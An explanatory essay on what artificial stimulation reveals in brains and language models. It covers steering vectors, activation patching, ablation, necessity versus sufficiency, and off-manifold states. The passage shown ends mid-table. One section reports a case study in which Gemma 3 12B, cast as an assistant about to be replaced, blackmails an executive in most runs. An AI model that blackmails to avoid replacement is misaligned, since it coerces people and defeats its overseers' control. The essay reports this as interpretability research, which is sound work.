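# What artificial stimulation of representations reveals about a model's actual computation

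## Injecting activity into brains and language models: the methods and the question

Artificial stimulation means putting activity into a network from outside and observing what the network then does. Neuroscientists do this to brains with electric current or light. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, do something similar to language models by shifting or overwriting the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the next word. Researchers in both fields usually use the results to argue about how the network works. If driving certain neurons makes an animal report upward motion, those neurons are presumably involved in how the animal sees upward motion. The same reasoning is sometimes wrong when applied to a language model.

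### A monkey and a language model

In the classic neuroscience experiment, from 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome had rhesus monkeys watch a patch of moving dots and report which of two opposite directions the dots moved in by looking at one of two lights. Only some of the dots moved together, while the rest jumped at random. Lowering the share of these "correlated" dots made the task harder. On half of the trials, the experimenters also passed a current through an electrode in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to a direction of motion. MT neurons that prefer the same direction sit together in columns, and a current of 10 microamperes directly excites cells within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip, so the current could drive mostly neurons with one preference.

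Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, report results for 62 stimulation sites in three monkeys. At 30 sites the current significantly changed the monkeys' choices, and at 29 of those the choices moved towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. In one experiment the current affected choices as much as adding 7.7% correlated dots to the display, and in another as much as adding 20.1%. A general disturbance of the brain is an unlikely explanation, because stimulation at two points only 250 micrometres apart, on either side of a border between opposite preferences, biased a monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect also shrank greatly or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

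*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes an early counterpart in language models. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the second from the first, multiplied the difference by five, and added it at the model's sixth layer while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". They did not retrain the model or change the prompt. Without the addition, the model continued with "you are a liar" and drifted into a quotation credited to Nick Cave. With it, the model wrote "you are the best person in my life" and went on about love as a gift of God. In another of the paper's examples, adding "Anger" minus "Calm" clearly changed the continuation of "I think you're", but the result is hard to call angry. Instead of a passage about Charlie Brown, the model produced a scrap of dialogue in which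 someone called Angela says something was her fault.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, this list has 3,584 entries per token. The forum post *I gave LLMs emotional damage* describes the residual stream as a memory that all the layers share. The contents of the list at one layer and position are called an activation, or state. At the start, the state holds little more than a learned list of numbers for the token. Each layer then computes something from the state and adds the result to it.

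A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position to another: at the word "in" of "The Colosseum is in", a head can draw mostly on the position of "Colosseum" and add some of what it finds there to the state at "in". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It takes many weighted sums of the state's entries, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. With *h* for the state, a typical layer does this:

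*h* → *h* + (output of the attention heads on the normalised states)
*h* → *h* + (output of the MLP on the normalised state)

Normalisation rescales a state to a standard size before a component receives it, often by dividing every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. Adding to one entry of a state can therefore shrink the others. For example, normalisation turns the state (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). Adding (0, 10) makes the state (3, 11), which normalises to about (0.37, 1.36). Later components receive a first number that is almost three-quarters smaller, although nothing was added to it.

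After the last layer, the network normalises the state once more and takes its dot product with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the score of that token as the next word. The model's probability for a token is proportional to *e* raised to its logit, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about seven times as likely, and one whose logit is 6 higher is about 400 times as likely.

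### Steering, patching and ablation on two numbers

Every component works by adding to the same list, so an experimenter can add to it too. Steering does this by adding a vector to the state while the model runs. The vector is usually the difference between the averages of two groups of samples. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that averaging over many samples removes variation unrelated to the behaviour, and the difference mostly captures what separates the two groups. In the version that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies, the experimenter multiplies the vector by a coefficient to set its strength and adds it at every position after the user's prompt. Addition changes the length of the state as well as its direction, so some researchers rotate the state towards the vector instead.

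Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt (the base), overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one, and measure how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. They can overwrite the whole state at one place, the output of one head or MLP, or a single neuron. The choice of source determines what the experiment can find. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source would show where the model keeps track of the language, but nothing about landmarks.

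Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The last of these is also a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda think the average is slightly better justified than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Experimenters can also ablate a direction by subtracting the part of the state that lies along it.

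Suppose the state at the end of the prompt, just before the output, is (3, 1) for the Colosseum prompt and (−1, 2) for the Louvre prompt. Suppose also that, ignoring normalisation, the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is twice the state's first number. Rome then leads by 6 on the Colosseum prompt, and Paris leads by 2 on the Louvre prompt. The average state is (2, 1) for prompts about Roman landmarks and (−1, 2) for prompts about Parisian ones. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the steering vector towards Paris, (−3, 1). These states already include the contribution of one attention head, which adds (2, 0) on the Colosseum prompt, (−2, 0) on the Louvre prompt and (0.5, 0) on average.

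| Intervention on the Colosseum run | New state | Rome's lead over Paris |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 6 |
| Steering, coefficient 1 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Steering, coefficient 2 | (−3, 3) | −6 |
| Patch of the whole state from the Louvre run | (−1, 2) | −2 |
| Patch of the second number only | (3, 2) | 6 |
| Head ablated to zero | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Head ablated to its average | (1.5, 1) | 3 |
| Head set to its value on the Louvre prompt | (−1, 1) | −2 |

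Steering with a coefficient of 2 gives the toy model a logit lead for Paris three times as large as the Louvre prompt does, but through a state that neither prompt produces. Only the whole-state patch is certain to install a state that the model produces at that place by itself. The toy model also simplifies the problem because its rule is known (the lead is twice the first number), whereas an experimenter working with a real model is trying to discover the rule.

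### What a successful push leaves open

Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector made a model write affectionately. The model may also use that direction when it writes an affectionate sentence without intervention. But the added vector may instead affect the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text, or it may be just similar enough to the representation the model normally uses to activate it.

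Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, often propose an answer and then backtrack with a "Wait" or a "But". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector from the tenth layer of a base model, the version that exists before reasoning training, made the reasoning model backtrack. Steering alone cannot confirm that backtracking runs through this single direction, though an optimist might expect it from this result. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two other directions, one for commitment to an answer and one for confidence in it. On nearly all the test datasets, the confidence direction was better at shifting the probability of a backtracking word. The two directions are also almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.028,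 where 1 would mean the same direction. An experimenter who tried only the commitment direction would therefore have missed a more effective and nearly unrelated one.

It helps to keep three claims apart:

- The information can be read from the state. Someone can train a simple classifier, called a probe, that recovers it.
- Changing the state changes the behaviour.
- The model normally uses the state, meaning that it relies on it to produce the behaviour when nobody intervenes.

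Neuroscientists have long known that being able to read information from neural activity doesn't show that the information affects behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that many kinds of information can be read from neural populations all over the brain, often in places where nobody has shown that the information matters for behaviour. A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the quantity of interest.

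The same gap appears in *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study of the open model Gemma 3 12B. The model plays an assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. In about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt, it resorts to blackmail. A probe on the model's state at the end of its reasoning predicted blackmail moderately well. Given one run that ended in blackmail and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 74% of the time. But subtracting the corresponding direction left the blackmail rate at 53% to 60%, a change within the noise. Deleting the direction from every layer reduced blackmail to zero, but only because the model produced gibberish.

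Another vector, built from desperate sentences and calm versions of the same sentences, did change the behaviour. Steering towards calm cut blackmail from 67% to 13% with every output still coherent, and steering towards desperation raised it to 80%. With 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise amounts to two or three runs. The fall is much more convincing, though the author did not test a random vector of the same strength for comparison. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so their different effects may come from the layer and strength of the steering and have little to do with emotion.

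Researchers often infer that a system normally uses a representation because stimulating it changes behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls steering one of the most direct ways to test whether a feature causally influences behaviour or merely correlates with it. That is fair, so long as "influence" means what happens under steering. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares activation patching with optogenetics, the control of neurons with light, and concludes that such work shows which parts "causally implement" a capability. This is a claim about how the system normally works, and an intervention supports it only with further evidence.

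Research on MT provided such evidence. Newsome and colleagues recorded from 60 MT neurons while monkeys did the task. For 76% of the neurons, the weakest motion the neuron reliably signalled was within a factor of two of the weakest the monkey could report, so MT activity carried information about the motion. Stimulation showed the effect of changing that activity, and lesions tested whether monkeys normally relied on it. After a small injection of neurotoxin into MT, a monkey needed three to eight times as much correlated motion to do the task but saw stationary gratings as well as before. The researchers still concluded only that the judgements rest "in part" on these neurons. They had picked a display that suited MT, one monkey with a small lesion recovered within a week, and they expressly allowed that most motion perception might depend on something else.

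### Access to a model and access to a brain

Language models are, in practice, far easier to experiment on than brains. Newsome et al. did not know exactly which neurons their current reached. They had mapped preferred directions only along the line of the electrode, and they were almost certain that the current also affected neighbouring columns in some experiments. In an open model, an experimenter can read every number at every layer and set it to any value. He et al. note that patching, which replaces the representation of one input with that of another, is often technically infeasible in a brain.

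Experiments are also easier to repeat in a language model. A neuron can fire differently in two identical trials, so the experimenters in MT had to compare large groups of trials with and without current. A language model's main source of randomness is the draw of each next word from its probabilities, which the experimenter controls. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same prompt gives the same activations each time, so the experimenter can compare two runs that differ only in the intervention. This requires access to the weights. When a company offers a model only through an online interface, outsiders are in some ways worse placed than a neuroscientist with an electrode.

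Full access to a model is not enough to identify which states are natural. The model can compute with any list of 3,584 numbers, but ordinary text produces only a small part of the possible lists. In the Gemma study, random vectors at twice the standard strength left no coherent output, which made the problem visible, but an unnatural state can also produce fluent text.

Access to a component also doesn't reveal what it is for. He et al. warn that a component's role may change between tasks or contexts, in both brains and models. In the MT experiments, researchers recorded from each site before stimulating it, so they knew what the neurons responded to and matched the display to it. The name of a steering vector is weaker evidence of what the vector represents. "Love" minus "Hate" describes two prompts that somebody chose, and the experimenter still has to find out whether the model treats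 the difference between them as love.

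## Deciding what the experiment is meant to show: necessity, sufficiency or normal use

When researchers report that a vector "controls" affection, or that an attention head "is responsible for" a fact, they have usually either added some activity and seen the behaviour appear, or removed some and seen it disappear. In the first case they call the component sufficient for the behaviour, and in the second they call it necessary. A component can pass both tests even if the model doesn't normally use it to produce the behaviour.

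Logicians use "necessary" and "sufficient" more strictly than experimenters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that water and oxygen are necessary for human life. Being born within the sound of the Bow Bells is, by the traditional definition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. These statements allow no exceptions, whereas an experimental result holds only for certain prompts, one way of changing the component, and whatever the rest of the network was doing at the time.

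### What restoring or corrupting a part can find

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that activation patching can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction of copying. They call a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour "clean", and a matched prompt on which it doesn't "corrupted". Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour comes back, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. The two methods can pick out different components, even though they look symmetrical.

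In an AND gate, component C is active only if A and B both are, and only C feeds the output. All three are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. Restoring C in the corrupted run restores the behaviour, but restoring A or B alone does not, because the other is still inactive. An experimenter who only denoises therefore finds C and misses A and B. Noising reveals all three, because corrupting any one of them in the clean run breaks the behaviour.

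In an OR gate, C is active if either A or B is. Restoring any one of A, B or C brings the behaviour back. But corrupting only A or only B in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still activates C, so noising identifies only C.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the representations of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value contains the result of the earlier steps and restoring it is enough to recover the answer. Components near the output therefore tend to look sufficient, regardless of how much of the computation they perform.

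Brains show OR-like patterns too. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. Anyone planning experiments from those studies alone could have missed that activating it is sufficient for retrieval. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes a sound-location experiment in which the large deficit that researchers often attribute to losing the primary auditory cortex appeared only when the experimenters also silenced a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. That result fits an OR gate, but it would also fit two areas whose contributions add up.

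*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats addition as a separate type of gate, called an ADDER gate. Its output C is the sum of its inputs A and B, so restoring one input brings back part of the effect, and corrupting one removes part of it.

| Gate | Restoring one input | Corrupting one input | Which method finds every input |
|---|---|---|---|
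| AND | No change | Behaviour breaks | Noising |
| OR | Behaviour returns | No change | Denoising |
| ADDER | Part of the effect returns | Part of the effect is lost | Either |

Chen and colleagues use this pattern to classify connections. They search for a circuit (the components and connections that carry out a behaviour) once with noising and once with denoising. They assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be equally fine-grained, or some ADDER connections are misclassified. Most existing methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they recover OR gates only in part or not at all. A preference for small circuits makes this worse, because one route through an OR gate is enough to reproduce the output and the search can discard the other.

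Components in a transformer usually combine by addition, because each one adds its output to the residual stream, so necessity is a matter of degree. In the Colosseum example, zeroing the attention head only shrinks the lead of "Rome", so the head looks unnecessary. Replacing the head's value with the one from the Louvre prompt puts "Paris" ahead, so the head looks necessary. Both results are correct, so anyone who calls a component necessary has to say what they replaced it with and what they measured.

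Sufficiency also depends on the strength of the intervention. Suppose A and B each contribute 1 on clean prompts, and the behaviour appears once their sum reaches 2. With natural values this is an AND gate, so restoring A alone does not produce the behaviour. A steering vector that pushes A to 2 produces it even with B at zero, but this makes A sufficient only at a value higher than the model ever reaches on its own.

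### Passing both tests without normal use

A component might output two numbers, *p* and *q*. On clean prompts *p* is 1, and on all others it is 0, while *q* is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Later layers produce the behaviour if either number reaches 1. Injecting a vector that sets *q* to 1 produces the behaviour, so the component is sufficient. Zeroing the component on clean prompts stops the behaviour, so it is also necessary. But the injection worked through *q*, which ordinary prompts never activate, while the ablation worked by removing *p*. The two results are therefore about different parts of the component's output. Patching in the output from a real clean run would have avoided this mistake, because *q* is 0 there too and only *p* would have changed.

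A component that never varies can also pass tests of necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the behaviour again appears when A + B reaches 2, but B is 1 on every prompt and A is 1 only on clean ones. Removing B abolishes the behaviour, and raising B to 2 produces it on every prompt. The model needs B, but B can't be how it distinguishes clean prompts from the rest, because B is the same on all of them. A researcher would therefore be wrong to call B "the representation of the trigger".

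A component can also fail both tests and still be in use. Suppose C is active if A and B are both active, or if D and E both are, and all four are active on the clean prompt. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't activate C, because B is still missing. Corrupting A alone in the clean run leaves C active, because D and E are enough to activate it. The experimenter would have to restore A and B together, or corrupt A and D together, to see that A helps activate C.

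### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Neuroscientists have argued about these words for decades. In the late 1970s, researchers were using "command neuron" loosely, and Kupfermann and Weiss proposed defining it as a cell whose activity is necessary and sufficient for a specific behaviour, as they recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990). The phrase "necessary and sufficient" later became very popular in optogenetics, where the experimenter usually controls a whole population of cells.

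Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that biologists use "necessary and sufficient" differently from logicians. In logic, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, because all squares have these properties and nothing else does. Stimulating and silencing neurons almost never establishes such an equivalence. The rest of the brain is active during the experiment, some of the stimulated cells may contribute nothing, and artificial stimulation may differ from natural activity. They object most to "sufficient", because a manipulation that triggers a process doesn't carry out the whole process. They would replace the phrase with "indispensable and inducing". According to The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), they count only three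 command neurons that meet the strict criteria, one each in a lobster, a sea slug and a fruit fly.

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, not as a definition. Geneticists call a gene necessary if the process fails without it. They call it sufficient if extra activity of the gene makes the process happen too much, or at a time or place where it normally doesn't. Everyone understands that the gene also needs an organism around it. Anderson and Sternberg think replacing "sufficient" with "inducing" would only swap one synonym for another. They also think the experiments are useful. Cancer researchers spent decades on phenomena such as changes in the fluidity of cell membranes before genetic tests identified genes that cause cancer.

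The AND and OR gates support Anderson and Sternberg's view of the value of the two experiments. An input that is necessary but not sufficient points to an AND gate, and one that is sufficient but not necessary points to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues' procedure does little more than compare the necessary components with the sufficient ones. But the phrase "necessary and sufficient" causes trouble, because in both gates the only component that meets both conditions is C, the last step before the output. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, it is the final neuron. Researchers who prize components that meet both conditions will keep finding ones close to the output and overlook the ones that feed them.

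Anderson and Sternberg also concede that if activating a population of neurons evokes a behaviour and inhibiting the same population blocks it, different cells in that population may be responsible for the two results. They suggest writing "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". This is the problem of *p* and *q*, and the rewording doesn't solve it if we want to know which content the model uses.

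Anderson and Sternberg have a better answer to the complaint that a necessary part may matter only indirectly. Yoshihara and Yoshihara give the example of an animal that stops fighting because it has lost the neurons that control its legs. Anderson and Sternberg compare such a part to petrol: a car won't run without it, but a full tank makes the car no faster than half a tank. They call this role permissive, and call the accelerator's role instructive because more pressure gives more speed. Increasing a component's activity can distinguish the two roles, but it can't settle what the component represents. The constant B above acts like an accelerator when an experimenter increases it, although it never changes in ordinary operation.

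In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study …*, Grace Lindsay makes a more practical objection. A brainstem structure may be called "sufficient" for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs, vocal cords and the right chemical state in every circuit between the structure and the muscles. These conditions are sufficient only together, and experimenters almost never know all of them. A slightly different experiment can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion. In the AND gate, restoring A fails on a prompt where B is inactive and works on one where B is active, so two teams using different prompts could disagree about A and both report their results correctly. Lindsay would rather researchers used perturbations to build models of the whole process. Language-model researchers can at least list their prompts, so that others know which conditions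 the claim covers.

### Only the variable that the experimenter sets

An intervention also supports fewer causal conclusions than its results suggest. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, base this argument on randomisation, which means setting a variable independently of the others. The relationship between the randomised variable and anything that changes with it is causal, but relationships among the remaining variables are still only correlations.

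In one example, an experimenter uses light to randomise the firing of neurons that project from area A to area B of a mouse's brain. The experiment can show that this firing changes both activity in B and behaviour. It doesn't follow that the activity in B changes behaviour, because the stimulation may affect behaviour by a route that doesn't involve B.

The same problem arises when someone steers a language model at layer 6 and a probe at layer 12 then shows more affection. Suppose that each unit of the steering coefficient raises the probe's reading by 2 and the affection in the text by 3, through separate routes. The two would correlate perfectly across steering strengths, even though what the probe measures has no effect on the text. To test for such an effect, the experimenter has to intervene at layer 12 as well. They can keep steering at layer 6, hold the layer 12 state at its unsteered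 value along the probe's direction, and check whether the added affection disappears. This takes a few lines of code in an open model, so experimenters have little excuse for skipping it.

The experimenter directly sets a vector, which is a list of numbers, and not "love" itself. If the vector also makes the text more formal or more religious, the experiment shows only that the combination of love, formality and religiousness has an effect. Jazayeri and Afraz treat causal claims about variables that nobody can control directly as "shades of gray", and most concepts in a language model are variables of this kind.

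### Where a fact is, and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model stores a fact at the layer where an edit can change what it states as fact. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, an early open model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate a fact, the researchers used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the representation of the subject, which in one example, about the Space Needle, cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored clean activations a few layers at a time and recorded how much of the probability returned. To change a fact, they edited the model's weights, the learned numbers that stay the same from prompt to prompt, so that the model gave a new, false answer.

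Earlier researchers had used tracing to choose which layers to edit, but Hase and colleagues found that it didn't help. At layer 6, the default for an editing method called ROME, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But layer choice left far more variance unexplained for the other editing methods and goals they tried, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never accounted for more than an additional 3.2%.

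Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Information about a fact builds up over many layers, and they suggest that an edit at one layer can override what has accumulated at others. A successful edit therefore shows that changing that layer can change the output, but the model may have stored the fact elsewhere.

That result is from 2023 and covers short factual prompts in small models. More recent work has found the same gap in other forms. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a probe recovered a concept accurately but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour, and the blackmail probe in Gemma fits this pattern.

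### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues propose sorting every claim by the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. For refusals, a claim on the lowest rung, association, is that activity at some layer predicts whether the model will refuse. A claim on the middle rung, intervention, is that changing that activity changes how often the model refuses. A claim on the top rung, the counterfactual, is that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request it had complied with. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

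The finding that a steering vector reliably produces refusals belongs on the middle rung. Joshi and colleagues call such a vector a control handle. Saying that the model "has a refusal variable" is a stronger claim, which this finding doesn't establish, because the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work as well, and the effect may bypass the model's natural computation. To support the stronger claim, they would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompts, affects refusal specifically, and combines with the model's other computations as a real variable would.

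A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The study judged claims largely by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects how the claims were worded more than whether they were wrong.

Their treatment of necessity seems too pessimistic for language models. They place it on the top rung, as a claim about what would have happened on a given input without the component, and regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But an experimenter with access to the weights can rerun the same prompt with the component replaced. The open questions are which replacement counts as removing the component and whether other components compensate for the loss.

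In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a component matters to a behaviour (causal relevance) from what the component does (causal role). Ablation, patching and steering can show relevance, but the same effect is often compatible with several roles. Jazayeri and Afraz illustrate the difference with an old riddle: if removing a transistor from a radio adds noise to the sound, is the transistor's function to reduce noise? Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is thought to perform, then predicting where an intervention should have effects and what it should leave unchanged.

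If the head in the Colosseum example reads the city from the landmark's position, copying its output from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower should favour "Paris" much as copying it from the Louvre prompt does. Copying it from a prompt in Italian about the Colosseum should leave "Rome" ahead. Blocking the head from reading the landmark's position should remove its contribution. A head that amplified a city name already present at the word "in" could pass the two copying tests but would fail the last one.

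The evidence that a researcher needs therefore depends on which claim they want to make:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The state contains the information | A probe recovers it on new inputs |
| Changing the state can produce the behaviour | An injection produces the behaviour in runs that lack it, and random vectors of the same size don't |
| The behaviour depends on the component | Corrupting the component breaks the behaviour, with the prompts and the replacement stated; if nothing changes, the experimenter also corrupts possible alternatives together with it |
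| A later state passes the effect on | Holding that state at its undisturbed value removes the effect |
| The component performs a particular operation | Interventions give results that this account predicts and rival accounts don't |
| The model normally uses the representation | It varies with the input in ordinary runs; moving it between naturally occurring values changes the behaviour as predicted, once alternative routes are held fixed; and the effect travels through components that do the same work in ordinary runs |

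## Checking whether the injected state is one the network ever produces

To test how a network normally uses a representation, an experimenter has to move that representation between values that occur naturally, and so has to know which states the network produces by itself. Neuroscientists encountered this problem early, because an electrode or a flash of light rarely drives neurons in a pattern the brain would produce.

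### The clock and its cogwheels

Jazayeri and Afraz imagine a Martian who wants to understand a clock and has a tool that can move every atom in it. The Martian would learn very little by moving atoms at random, and would do better to turn a whole cogwheel, which keeps the wheel's atoms in the same positions relative to one another. The Martian can choose the cogwheel's angle at random, so the experiment still supports causal conclusions.

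If each neuron gets its own axis, the activity of three neurons at one moment is a point in three-dimensional space. Connections and inputs prevent neurons in a brain from varying independently, so their activity during a task fills only a small part of that space, which Jazayeri and Afraz call the intrinsic manifold. An on-manifold perturbation moves the activity to another point that it also reaches without interference, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it to a point that it otherwise never reaches. In the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*, Jazayeri gives the example of a neuron A that is usually quiet when neuron B is active. If an experimenter activates both and some strange behaviour follows, the result is hard to interpret.

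A change can be natural for some neurons but unnatural for the whole population. Suppose neuron 1's activity always equals the sum of neurons 2 and 3, so (3, 1, 2) and (5, 4, 1) are both natural. An experimenter who starts from (3, 1, 2) and sets neurons 2 and 3 to 4 and 1 gets (3, 4, 1). Neurons 2 and 3 naturally take those values, but only when neuron 1 is at 5. Jazayeri and Afraz conclude that even perturbations that are on-manifold for the neurons under study are off-manifold for the brain as a whole.

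Patching has the same limitation. A whole-state patch from the Louvre run puts a natural state at one position, but the states at other positions still come from the Colosseum prompt, and the model may never produce that combination. A state can also be unnatural because of when it occurs. Jazayeri and Afraz give each moment of a trial its own manifold, so they count a jump to a pattern that normally comes later as off-manifold. Similarly, a state that is common at layer 20 may be unnatural at layer 6.

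They call the smallest set of features that controls a behaviour its neural code. What a result shows about the code depends on the kind of perturbation:

| Perturbation | The behaviour changes as predicted | The behaviour doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| On-manifold | The neurons contain the code, and a smaller group may be enough | The neurons' activity only accompanies the behaviour, or the experimenter needs to control other or more neurons |
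| Off-manifold | The neurons contain the code, and the correlations that the experimenter broke may not matter for it | Very little |

An experiment on mice shows why an off-manifold failure is uninformative. Silencing the premotor cortex in one hemisphere had no effect on the activity that prepares a movement, but this was because the intact hemisphere compensated, not because the area was irrelevant. Silencing it in both hemispheres strongly disrupted that activity, even after the researchers accounted for the larger volume of silenced tissue.

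An experiment can be useful even if it puts the network in a state it never produces on its own. When researchers cooled a region of a songbird's brain, the bird sang more slowly but kept the overall profile of its song, so the region controls the song's speed. But unnatural states can also produce unnatural results. People whose retinas were stimulated almost one cone at a time reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen. Jazayeri and Afraz suspect that researchers who had started with this experiment could have missed that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

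Their reading of off-manifold successes seems too generous for language models. They warn that an unnatural pattern can engage extraneous pathways, but mainly expect strange or unselective behaviour to reveal this. In a language model, a dormant pathway could instead produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter predicted.

The monkey experiments in MT were less exposed to this problem because the natural activity of neurons in one column mostly rises and falls together, so a current that raises all of it stays fairly close to the manifold. But Shenoy and Kao (2021) say in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* that electrical or optical stimulation generally produces activity outside the manifold unless the experimenter takes the manifold into account. Staying inside it generally requires exciting and inhibiting individual neurons with millisecond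 precision.

### Mixing two natural states

Many interventions on a model overwrite only part of a state, such as one neuron or one direction. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing part of one natural state with the matching part of another can produce an unnatural state.

Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), so (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and keeps the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1). This state is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, from the centre, well outside the disc. If the natural states fill a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, patched states are sure to stay inside only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every permitted value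 of one number can occur with every permitted value of the others.

The proof shows that some mixes fall outside the region, but not that most do. If the experimenter picks both states uniformly at random from the disc, about 9% of the mixes fall outside it. If the natural states form a thin ring, almost every mix falls outside the ring.

Grant and colleagues then measured departures in real models for three methods:

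- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average states, as most steering does.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its reconstruction only approximates the original state.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap between two runs so that the output changes as a hypothesised variable would predict.

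They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to form another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same for sparse autoencoder reconstructions in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The Fréchet distance, another measure of the distance between clouds, was 1.99 between reconstructions and real states, and 0.22 between two samples of real states.

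Mean-difference patching and DAS often change the model's answers as intended, but that doesn't show that the injected state is one the network produces naturally. Grant and colleagues add that a departure from natural states doesn't by itself invalidate a result.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure can mislead only if something later in the network responds to it. If a layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*, and a push *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then the layer's output doesn't change, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. In the Colosseum toy model, an experimenter could set the second number to 100 without affecting the lead of "Rome". Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless for claims about the layer as a whole. Later layers may also correct some disturbances that reach them.

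A departure is pernicious if it activates what they call a hidden pathway, which is a dormant pathway in the sense used here. They give a small synthetic example. The state consists of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which feed three units:

U1 = 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5
U2 = *b* − 0.5
U3 = *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative. The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. It naturally produces two states for each answer. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the experimenter adds this vector to the B states.

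| State | Value | U1 | U2 | U3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
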